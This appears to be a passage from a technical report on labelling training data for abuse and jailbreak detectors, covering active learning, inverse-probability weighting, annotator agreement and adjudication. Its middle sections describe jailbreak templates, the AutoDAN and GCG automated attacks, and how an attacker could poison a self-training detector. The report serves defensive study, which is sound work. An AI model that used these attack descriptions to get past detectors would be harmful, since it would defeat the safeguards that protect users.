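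The current model scored a large random batch of production traffic, and the team used three streams to select examples from it for people to label. The first was a random sample, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic. The second was a random sample of examples that scored above a threshold in each category. The third used uncertainty sampling to select the examples with scores closest to 0.5. The team then weighted each group in proportion to the square root of its size, so that common kinds of traffic would not crowd out the rest. A group with 100 times as many examples as another would get about ten times the weight.

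To test the method, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each, the model scored 500,000 production samples and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of random samples. The increase ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for threatening hate, which made up 0.03% of the random samples and 0.67% of those chosen by active learning. A batch of 2,000 would therefore contain about 13 examples of threatening hate instead of fewer than one. The resulting classifiers also performed better in every category.

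The experiment compared the whole mixture with random sampling, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed. The high-score stream may have supplied many of the rare examples, since selecting data the model scores as likely harmful is a good way to find harmful examples when nearly everything is harmless.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, compared uncertainty sampling with a strategy of that kind. They used 1.1 million program files that people and companies had submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. Their system retrained its detector every week. It labelled a file malicious if the antivirus products agreed that it was, or if its own detector gave the file a high enough score. It sent the highest-scoring of the remaining files for review,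 up to a fixed budget, and labelled the rest benign.

This strategy relies on unreviewed files being labelled "benign" by default. A review therefore corrects the training data only if the verdict is "malicious", so reviewers should get the files most likely to receive that verdict. With 80 reviews a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%, uncertainty sampling detected 17 percentage points less malware than the full system. Part of that gap comes from the full system's automatic labelling steps, which the uncertainty-sampling version lacked.

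Without human review, the detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. Reviews beyond that added little. At 80 reviews a day, the system also caught 42% of the malicious files that every antivirus product had missed when they first appeared.

Eighty reviews a day is a small number, but it covered between 6% and 7% of the intake, because the dataset grew by about 1,200 files a day on average. Reviewing the same share of a million prompts would take more than 300 reviewers. Miller and colleagues warn that a larger pool of training data may need more reviews to get the full benefit.

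### Correcting for the choice

A training set full of suspicious and uncertain examples overstates how common abuse is in real traffic. In OpenAI's actively chosen samples, only 60% of the examples were safe, compared with 97% of the random ones. A detector trained on the chosen set may therefore greatly overestimate how likely abuse is.

The standard correction is to select prompts at random with known probabilities and weight each one by the inverse of its probability. Suppose 10,000 of a day's million prompts have uncertain scores. Annotators label 1,000 random prompts from that group and 1,000 from the other 990,000, and find 300 malicious prompts in the first sample and one in the second. About 15% of the labelled prompts are therefore malicious. But each label from the uncertain group represents 10 prompts and each label from the other group represents 990, so the estimate for all traffic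 is 3,000 plus 990 malicious prompts, or 0.4%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this principle. It selects each incoming example for labelling with a probability based on how much the remaining rules disagree about it, and weights the label by one over that probability. They proved that the algorithm eventually finds the best available rule, however noisy the labels are, as long as no example's probability falls too close to zero. Some earlier active learners could settle on a worse rule even with unlimited labels, because they had stopped sampling the examples that would have corrected them.

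The weights can make the estimate depend heavily on a single label. In the example above, the single malicious prompt in the large group accounts for a quarter of the estimate. The estimate would have been 0.3% if the annotators had happened to find none there, and 0.5% if they had found two.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a current method for measuring how much prohibited content people see on a platform. Risk scores change an item's chance of selection but never reduce it to zero, and weights then remove the resulting bias. A language model labels the sampled items, and the operators keep checking its labels against expert-reviewed examples. Labelling was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than an all-human process, at similar quality.

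### What bad labels cost

Miller and colleagues used a simulated reviewer instead of human ones, so they could set its error rate and measure the effect. For each file, the simulated reviewer gave the antivirus verdict from a scan at least eight months after the file first appeared. With no errors added, the detector caught 89% of malicious files, compared with 72% without reviews. When the reviewer recognised only 90% of malicious files and wrongly labelled 5% of benign ones as malicious, the detector caught 82%, losing seven of the 17 percentage points gained from reviewing.

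Real reviewers would probably do more damage than simulated ones with the same average error rate, because people tend to make the same mistake on similar cases, whereas the simulated errors were random. Malware also differs from most ambiguous prompts in having something close to a true answer, since a later scan can show that a file was malicious.

OpenAI audited its annotators' work to catch bad labels, without known correct answers to compare them with. The rate of agreement between annotators and auditors was useless for rare categories. If 0.03% of examples contain threatening hate, an annotator who marks everything as safe agrees with a perfect auditor 99.97% of the time. For each category, the team therefore audited ten random examples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. The first ten revealed examples wrongly labelled undesired, and the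 other ten indicated what annotators were missing. Such small samples can detect only serious problems. An annotator who is wrong on one in five of these examples would still pass a check of ten without a mistake about 11% of the time.

To find mistakes already in the dataset, the team split it in two, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. They flagged the examples where a model's score conflicted with the existing label. Auditors checked some of the flagged examples, and if more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators relabelled the entire flagged set. This method should be good at finding slips but is much less likely to find a prejudice the annotators share, because both models would learn it from their half of the data and their scores would match the biased labels in the other half.

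Markov and colleagues also tried to make up for lower data quality with quantity. They generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had real labelled ones, and labelled them according to what they had asked the model to write. Adding these examples made the classifier worse.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), published by Google, claims that a detector needs very few labels if they are good. It describes a process for finding unsafe ads, using clickbait as the example. A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign from a written description. The system then groups the ads under each label into clusters of similar examples. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the system picks pairs of similar ads with different labels, favouring pairs that represent a wider range of ads, and sends them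 to human experts. The experts therefore focus on ads near the boundary between clickbait and benign, without labelling many that are nearly the same.

Some of the experts' labels are used to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it. The fine-tuned model labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

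Krause and Chang judged the results by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They chose it because policy experts can disagree about ads, leaving no certain truth to compare with. They tested two tasks and two small models, first fine-tuning each model on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels and then, separately, on the experts' labels:

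| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels used for fine-tuning | about 400 | about 250 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Agreement of crowd with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model, crowd labels → expert labels | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels → expert labels | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, improved by 55% to 65% with a few hundred labels. The smaller model, with 1.8 billion, barely improved, although it matched its earlier performance with far less data. Neither model reached the experts' level of agreement. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

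It is hard to say how much of this came from choosing the right examples, because the expert and crowd datasets differed in who labelled them, how the system chose the ads, and the balance of classes, with about 40% positive examples in the expert datasets instead of 5%. A fairer test of the selection method would have had the same experts label 400 random ads. The test labels also came from the same process as the experts' training labels, which put a model trained on the crowd's reading of the policy at a disadvantage.

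Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. Agreement on their own harder task fell slightly short of that. If experts judging intent agree much less often than experts judging clickbait, a company can't assume that a few hundred of the intent experts' labels will be as useful.

### Detectors that label their own data

Piet and colleagues tried doing without new human labels, using the 2023 jailbreak dataset described earlier. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters as a detector, using one month of human-labelled prompts. The detector then labelled each week's new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on the growing collection as though its labels were correct.

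At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining on its own labels cut this to 0.3%. Retraining every week on human labels for every prompt did no better.

The detector could learn from its own output because jailbreaks in the dataset changed slowly. A slightly altered version of a familiar template still scored high enough for the detector to label it correctly, and training on that version prepared it for the next. The method works as long as each change is small.

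Several experiments show the limits of self-training. When the researchers started from one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector with no retraining and 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. Smaller models also benefited less. TinyLlama, about a third of the size, reached 94.6% on its own labels and 99.7% on human ones.

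To save computing power, Piet and colleagues tried retraining only on the half of the data with the least certain scores. Detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. With only the least certain tenth, it fell to 96.8%, below that of the detector that had never been retrained. Uncertainty sampling would send these same prompts to people. They are useful for training only if the labeller knows something the detector doesn't, and in this experiment the labels came from the detector itself.

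The match with full human labelling comes from favourable conditions. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates, so each template appeared about 40 times on average. All the jailbreaks were single messages, and nearly all used reusable templates written by humans. The researchers assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. An attacker who did adapt could try to plant prompts that the detector would mislabel and then learn from. Human judgment might also have mattered more on the borderline prompts that the researchers removed.

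Hindsight may also have helped. Miller and colleagues found that training their detector on labels from months later raised its measured performance from 72% to 91%, because those labels identified malware that nobody had recognised at the time. Piet and colleagues assembled their labels after 2023 ended, and annotators working in March of that year might have missed jailbreaks that were obvious later.

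The detector did much worse on attacks unlike those it had seen. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated methods of writing jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and it caught only 10% and 14%, respectively, of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Human labels for these attacks would have been valuable, but uncertainty sampling might never have selected them for labelling.

Human labelling lowers the expected error by e − h, where e is the probability that a prompt's default label is wrong and h is the probability that a person's label is wrong. For a prompt that scores near 0.5, e is about 50%, so if people get such prompts wrong 40% of the time, the gain is 10 percentage points. For a new kind of jailbreak that scores 0.02, the default label is "benign" and e is 100%. If a person recognises such attacks 95% of the time, the gain is 95 points, but the low score puts the prompt near the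 back of the queue for human review. Random sampling would eventually find these attacks. If one low-scoring prompt in 10,000 is a missed attack, ten annotators labelling 2,000 random low-scoring prompts a day between them would come across one about every five days.

Piet and colleagues propose a faster way to find these attacks, called active monitoring. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak template from the question inside it, and the system replaces that question with ten other harmful ones. If the answers cover at least five different types of harm, the system treats the template as a jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar. This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG ones. The researchers suggest using it to bring possible new threats to human analysts, since its false positive rate of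 1% may be too high for automatic retraining. On a busy service, that rate would also burden the analysts, because most of their cases would be harmless.

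## How often reviewers agree about intent

A company that asks people to label prompts rarely learns what the senders wanted, so it usually can't check the labels against the truth. Instead, it can ask a second person to label the same prompts and see how often the two agree. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, since both may make the same mistake, but if a prompt has one correct label and they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

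### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two people label the same 100 prompts, and each marks 20 as attacks. Both call 12 of the prompts attacks and 72 benign, so they agree on 84. If each had marked a random 20% of the prompts as attacks without reading them, they would still have agreed on 68% on average, because both would choose "attack" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "benign" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

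Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, agreement here is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Agreement on attacks alone looks similar, since when one reviewer marked a prompt as an attack, the other did so only 12 times in 20.

Raw agreement is misleading when attacks are rare, as in some categories in OpenAI's audits, and kappa corrects for this. If two reviewers each mark two of 100 prompts as attacks but choose different ones, they agree on 96% of the prompts, but kappa is about −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

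But kappa also depends on how common attacks are. Two reviewers who each judge 90% of attacks and 90% of benign prompts correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 82% of prompts whatever the share of attacks. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the prompts are attacks, 0.39 if 10% are, and 0.07 if 1% are. A low kappa can therefore come from rare attacks as well as from poor judgment, and kappas from studies with different mixes of prompts aren't directly comparable.

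Researchers often call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a scale from 1977. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), for example, required at least 0.60 before accepting its annotators' labels. These cut-offs are only conventions, and they don't reflect the consequences of a wrong label.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among three or more people. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it can also give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, which matters when people rarely choose exactly the same point. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use cybersecurity risks, pairs of annotators gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and were within one band of each other 86.8% of the time, and alpha was 0.615.

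### Agreement on borderline prompts

*Paved with True Intents* is the study most like a review queue. Its annotators wrote down each user's apparent goal. Its dataset, AIMS, consists of prompts that were difficult for a detector to classify. The researchers started with WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled, mostly synthetic prompts. They trained three copies of a language model on a tenth of it, averaged their estimates of how likely each remaining prompt was to be harmful, and kept prompts with an average from 0.35 to 0.65. Of the selected prompts, 70% were labelled adversarial in WildGuardMix, meaning that they used jailbreak tactics or similar disguises.

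Six university students with some training in language processing labelled the prompts. They saw only the prompt, wrote down the user's goal, and then chose one of four labels: Completely Safe, Uncertain Safe, Uncertain Harmful or Completely Harmful. One prompt described a fictional master poison-maker and asked how to become an apprentice. The annotator wrote that the user wanted a description of an apprenticeship in a role-playing story, and chose Uncertain Safe.

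The median annotation took 57 seconds. Annotators could flag prompts that were nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, and the researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because of these flags. That left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The removals probably excluded some of the hardest cases, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

More than one person labelled 225 of the prompts. After the researchers merged the four labels into "safe" and "harmful", kappa was 0.55. The paper describes most disagreements as local, between neighbouring points on the scale, but Uncertain Safe and Uncertain Harmful are also neighbours, and a disagreement between them changes the merged label. If "safe" and "harmful" were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means two annotators gave opposite verdicts about 22% of the time. If each prompt has a right answer, one of them was wrong each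 time they disagreed, so their average error rate was at least 11%. It could be much higher, because kappa counts shared mistakes as agreement.

The new labels differed from the WildGuardMix ones for 27.5% of prompts. Annotators changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%), perhaps because cover stories had led to some harmful prompts being labelled safe originally.

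This doesn't show that more than a quarter of the original labels were wrong. If two students disagreed about 22% of the time, one student relabelling another's work would have changed nearly as many labels. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, the paper that introduced WildGuardMix, checked a sample of 500 items and found that GPT-4's labels of prompt harm matched the human majority 92% of the time. A lower match rate was likely for the AIMS prompts because they came from the part of the collection where a detector was least certain.

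The researchers also tested whether the new labels made better training data, changing only the annotations and keeping the prompts and training method the same. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.800 when trained on the original labels, 0.811 with the new human labels, and 0.822 with both the new labels and the written intents.

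These gains are small. The 95% confidence intervals for two related detectors in the same study extend about 0.012 to either side, so each gain is about as large as the uncertainty. Other experiments in the paper had similar results. The researchers trained 12 combinations of a large "teacher" model and a smaller "student", and nine did better with intents than without. Human-written intents were best in six of those nine, and teacher-written intents in the other three. In a separate experiment, rewarding a model for stating an intent that matched the human one raised its F1 from 0.818 to 0.836.

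Written descriptions of intent therefore seem to help a detector only slightly. They are still interpretations of the text, because many of the prompts did not come from real users.

### Prompts, responses and intents

The kappa of 0.55 measures agreement on harm labels. The researchers could only calculate how similar the sentences describing intent were in meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, pairs of human-written sentences averaged 0.62, and pairs of one human-written sentence and one from a small language model averaged 0.50. No threshold on that scale separates "same intent" from "different intent".

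Agreement depends heavily on what reviewers are judging, and it is highest when they judge whether a model refused. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), six annotators sorted the same 100 responses into refusals and compliance, with an average kappa of about 0.9. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the same group of annotators had a kappa of at least 0.74 for refusals but no higher than 0.25 when they scored structured descriptions of intent. Part of that drop probably comes from the form, which had five fields to score.

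Intent can be harder to label than topic, even when nobody suspects an attack. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), annotators labelling political prompts agreed almost perfectly on topic (kappa 0.96) but less on intent (0.63), mainly because they were inconsistent about whether value-laden questions called for an opinion.

Reviewers agree much more often on clear-cut prompts than on borderline ones. Two annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of 500 cases. Agreement on prompt harm was much lower when Rao and colleagues asked three annotators to label 1,725 pairs of prompts and responses, many with jailbreak tactics.

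In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues had two people judge whether 1,050 model responses complied with a malicious request. The two agreed on 92.57% of responses, with a kappa of 0.664. One marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93, just over half of the 171 responses that at least one of them marked as harmful.

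Mishra and colleagues also report a PABAK of 0.851, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it has the same weakness as raw agreement when harmful cases are rare.

The same study reports a kappa of 0.06 between the source datasets' labels of prompts and an AI model's labels of the responses. This figure is easy to misread as agreement between two people. The labels differ mostly because the models gave safe answers to malicious prompts.

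*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to disabled people, such as dangerous advice, stereotyping and pity. Four annotators with experience of disability rated 175 prompts for harmfulness, and two of them judged each of 525 responses from three models. The two agreed on 73% of the responses, but the average kappa was only 0.31. When one annotator called a response harmful, the other agreed about 48% of the time.

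| Study | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *SORRY-Bench* | Response: refusal or compliance | about 0.90 |
| *SalamahBench* | Prompt: harmful or not | 0.82 |
| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Response: refusal or not | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Rao and colleagues | Response: refusal or not | 0.72 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Response: complies with malicious intent or not | 0.66 |
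| *Templated or fully synthetic?* | Intent of a political prompt | 0.63 |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompt: harmfulness from 1 to 5 | 0.63 (alpha) |
| Rao and colleagues | Prompt: harmful or not | 0.55 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Borderline prompt: harmful or not, after writing down the intent | 0.55 |
| Rao and colleagues | Response: harmful or not | 0.50 |
| Kim and colleagues | Response: harmful or not | 0.31 |
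| *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* | Structured description of intent | 0.08 to 0.25 |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the studies used different people, instructions and mixes of cases. For example, AIMS prompts may have been harder than those of Rao and colleagues, even though the figure for both was 0.55. The annotators also worked from text, whereas a live reviewer can look at an account's history, which might improve agreement or give two reviewers more to disagree about.

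### Why people disagree

To improve agreement, a company has to know why its reviewers disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policies and differing values. When reviewers judge intent, missing context is a fourth.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for these causes in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. They fitted a simple set of rules, such as "unsafe if the user gives false facts and the model changes the subject", to each annotator's past labels. They then compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

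Some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the model responded safely. They were supposed to judge only the model's response, so clearer instructions could prevent these mistakes. Instructions do less to prevent careless errors, such as skimming a long prompt or pressing the wrong key. Reducing those errors requires spot checks and a manageable workload.

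Other annotators objected when the model changed the subject without correcting the user. The experts had labelled these responses safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. The company has to decide whether it is and write that into the policy.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited a dataset for which Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful responses from a model. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get more varied results, and the workers' prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one asking what the model would write in alphabet soup.

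The best evidence that instructions help reviewers agree comes from an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feelings, 0.15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. A one-line definition of "adversarial intent" may therefore do little to improve agreement, although the experiment didn't test judgments of intent.

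Detailed guidelines can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. In the phishing example, two reviewers may disagree because one imagines a security trainer and the other a fraudster. If the guidelines called every request for a phishing email malicious, the two would agree, but the company would know no more about who sent the request. Since reviewers can't determine that from the text, a better fix is to give them both the account's history or let them answer "can't tell".

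Differing values are harder to deal with. In DisaBench, kappa was 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for those that might ignore a disability where it was relevant, while agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. Kim and colleagues argue that vague guidelines can't explain the low agreement, because the same guidelines worked well for the clearer categories. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since guidelines that are clear about physical harm can still be vague about pity. A company can still write a rule for such cases, but it should acknowledge that it is choosing one group's view over another's.

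In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two people disagreed about 78 responses, and the first person alone marked 68 of those as harmful. Slips of attention should have produced a more even split. The two probably had different ideas of how much help counts as compliance, which a few worked examples might fix.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human annotators across 14 studies and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts that also divided people. The models also disagreed with each other more on those texts. Careless mistakes should be scattered across easy and hard texts, so this pattern suggests that ambiguous texts or instructions cause much of the disagreement, though it doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

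Reviewers may find it especially hard to agree about dual-use requests. When four students rated responses for Uppaal and colleagues, their ratings on one of the two scales showed about twice as much disagreement for dual-use prompts as for benign or malicious ones. On the other scale, they disagreed slightly more for malicious prompts than for dual-use ones.

### Turning several labels into one

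Even with good instructions, some labels will conflict, and a company has to decide what to record. The simplest method is majority vote, which Rao and colleagues used for their test set. They dropped cases where no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. Majority vote discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 decision. Dropping the unresolved cases also makes a test set easier than the traffic it represents.

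Majority vote gives everyone equal weight, even if some annotators are much more accurate. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each person's reliability without a set of correct answers. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each annotator misses an attack or labels a harmless prompt as one. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to people with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

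Suppose the method estimates that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and that half of all prompts are malicious. The best annotator calls a prompt malicious and the other two call it benign. The relative weight for "malicious" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for "benign" it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the prompt is malicious is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, so the method labels it malicious despite the majority vote.

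The method's weakness is that it estimates annotators' reliability from how well they agree. If four generalists mistake exploit jargon for hostility and a fifth annotator, a security specialist, does not, the method will rate the specialist as unreliable. It also assumes that each prompt has one true label and that annotators' mistakes are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful for borderline prompts.

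Adjudication sends disputed cases to another person. This helps most when that person knows something the original reviewers didn't, such as the account's history or the purpose of a rule. An adjudicator with the same information and training only adds one more opinion.

DisaBench is a good example of how much the choice of method can matter. The two annotators agreed on 382 responses and called 67 of them harmful, or 17.5%. A fifth rater with experience in testing AI systems for failures decided the other 143, and called 57 harmful and 86 safe. This raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%. The same labels would support several other figures:

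| Treatment of the 143 disputed responses | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Let the fifth rater decide | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count each as half harmful | 138.5 of 525 | 26.4% |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The highest rate is about three times the lowest, even though no annotator's judgment changed. The adjudicator's background also matters. Kim and colleagues note that the fifth rater, who had no personal experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the topic. Comparisons between models were more stable. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest harm rate and Phi-4 the lowest, whether or not the disputed responses were included. A company that reports what share of its flagged prompts were malicious should therefore say how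 it broke ties, especially if it wants to compare the figure with another company's.

The last option is to keep all the labels. If two of three annotators call a prompt malicious, the training data can record 0.67 instead of 1. Röttger and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement when the aim is to learn what different people believe, and using a single written standard when the aim is to apply a company's policy. A review queue needs both approaches because it produces training labels and decisions about accounts.

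The spread of annotators' labels doesn't measure how likely the sender is to be malicious. If ten annotators each think malice is 55% likely, all ten may label the prompt malicious, and the recorded share will be 100%. A company that wants to know how sure its annotators are has to ask them directly, as AIMS did with its four-point scale.

### How many people should label each prompt

A small group of annotators gives a poor estimate of how much people disagree. If opinion on a prompt is evenly divided, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, and ten will split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time.

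In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of research at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more than ten in many cases, and mention harmful intent as a subjective concept that may have no single right label.

*Forest vs Tree* (2025), the research behind this advice, gives a more mixed answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated human ratings based on five real datasets, and two AI models, one of them made worse by a known amount. They then looked for the fewest ratings that could reliably detect the difference, and the best way to split them between more items and more raters per item.

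The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When each model was compared with the majority label, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. For DICES, this took 1,000 ratings, one for each simulated conversation. When the full spread of opinion was compared, DICES needed only 500 ratings, but with 80 raters per conversation.

With 80 raters per conversation, 500 ratings cover about six conversations. That may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but six prompts are too few to test a jailbreak detector because they would leave out nearly every kind of attack. Pandita and colleagues also note that they haven't checked their results against newly collected human data.

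Earlier work is also divided on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once each gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make better use of a fixed budget.

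All these budgets may be too low if the same few people do most of the labelling, because one person's habits then affect many labels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulations while tracking which rater gave each label. In a dataset of toxic comments that people had labelled in batches, the number of ratings needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The same problem could affect AIMS, where six students each labelled about 320 prompts from a different slice of the detector's scores. A strict student would make their slice look more harmful than the others.

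The simulations give some support to labelling many prompts once each when training a detector, though they tested how to compare models, not how to train them. A company could then collect ten or more labels for each prompt in a small sample of borderline cases, to learn how much people disagree.

Extra reviewers are more expensive in a live queue. In the earlier example, 10,940 flagged prompts a day required 55 reviewers. If two people reviewed every case and a third settled the 22% on which they disagreed, the company would need about 120. The extra reviews would catch many slips, but they would do little for cases that depend on evidence outside the prompt.

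## Crowd workers, experts, affected people and AI models as labellers

Who labels a prompt can matter as much as how many people label it, and several studies have tested this by giving the same items to different kinds of labeller.

### Crowd workers and policy experts

The clearest comparison comes from DICES, the set of chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. People created the conversations by trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The researchers then recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and each rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. Raters answered 16 questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every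 conversation the same label.

A trust-and-safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. If the experts labelled half of the conversations unsafe, roughly the share the sampling aimed for, the crowd's majority missed 60% of the unsafe conversations, and kappa between the crowd's majority and the experts was only about 0.32.

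Majority voting probably explains part of the gap, because a conversation that 45 of 104 raters call unsafe still counts as safe. A company could miss fewer unsafe conversations by flagging any that a third of crowd workers call unsafe.

The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the comparison measures how closely ordinary people's judgments match the experts' own standard. It doesn't show that the experts were better at recognising harm. Google's clickbait study had a similar gap between crowd workers and experts.

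### Harms that need specialist knowledge

Policy experts know the rules, but they may not understand the subject of a prompt. Reviewers have to understand what an answer would let someone do before they can judge why that person asked for it.

This is probably hardest in biology. A question about changing how a laboratory grows a microbe could be routine, or it could be about a problem faced mainly by people trying to make a weapon. Reviewers with no training in biology can't tell which, so they can't check whether the detail requested fits the stated purpose.

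Labellers who know little about cyber security mistake harmless prompts for attacks and overlook potentially harmful ones. They may be alarmed by a question about how to kill a parent process without orphaning its children, which is ordinary system administration. A question about which log entries a certain tool leaves behind may seem dull to them, though the answer is as useful to an intruder as to an investigator.

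Reviewing prompts for fraud takes less technical training, but reviewers need to know how scams work. A request to polish a short email about a supplier's new bank details looks like office correspondence. A fraud investigator would recognise it as a common first step in invoice fraud and check whether the same account had asked for similar emails in other suppliers' names. A company could probably teach general reviewers to do this fairly quickly.

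General reviewers are usually expected to escalate technical cases, which works only if they notice that a case is technical. They would probably recognise the microbe case as technical but might not recognise the bank details case.

There seems to be no published study of how much better biologists, security professionals or fraud investigators are than general reviewers at judging intent. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, labelling biomedical text. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) had AI models do this and concluded that they could be a cheap alternative to human labour, but that specialists still produced better labels. Specialists may also be biased. A penetration tester who sends exploit questions every day may be too quick to assume that other people who send them are testers.

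### How beliefs and background change labels

Labellers with the same training can still hold different beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much such beliefs affect ratings of offensive language. In one study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 social media posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set of questions that measures racist beliefs.

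Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less racist (r = −0.57), and this score accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also tended to find the posts less racist (r = −0.44), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find them more racist (r = 0.53).

The raters' own race mattered much less. On average, Black raters scored the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters scored them 3.59, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

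Effects were weaker for the other posts. Raters who were more traditional found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). Raters with higher scores for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09).

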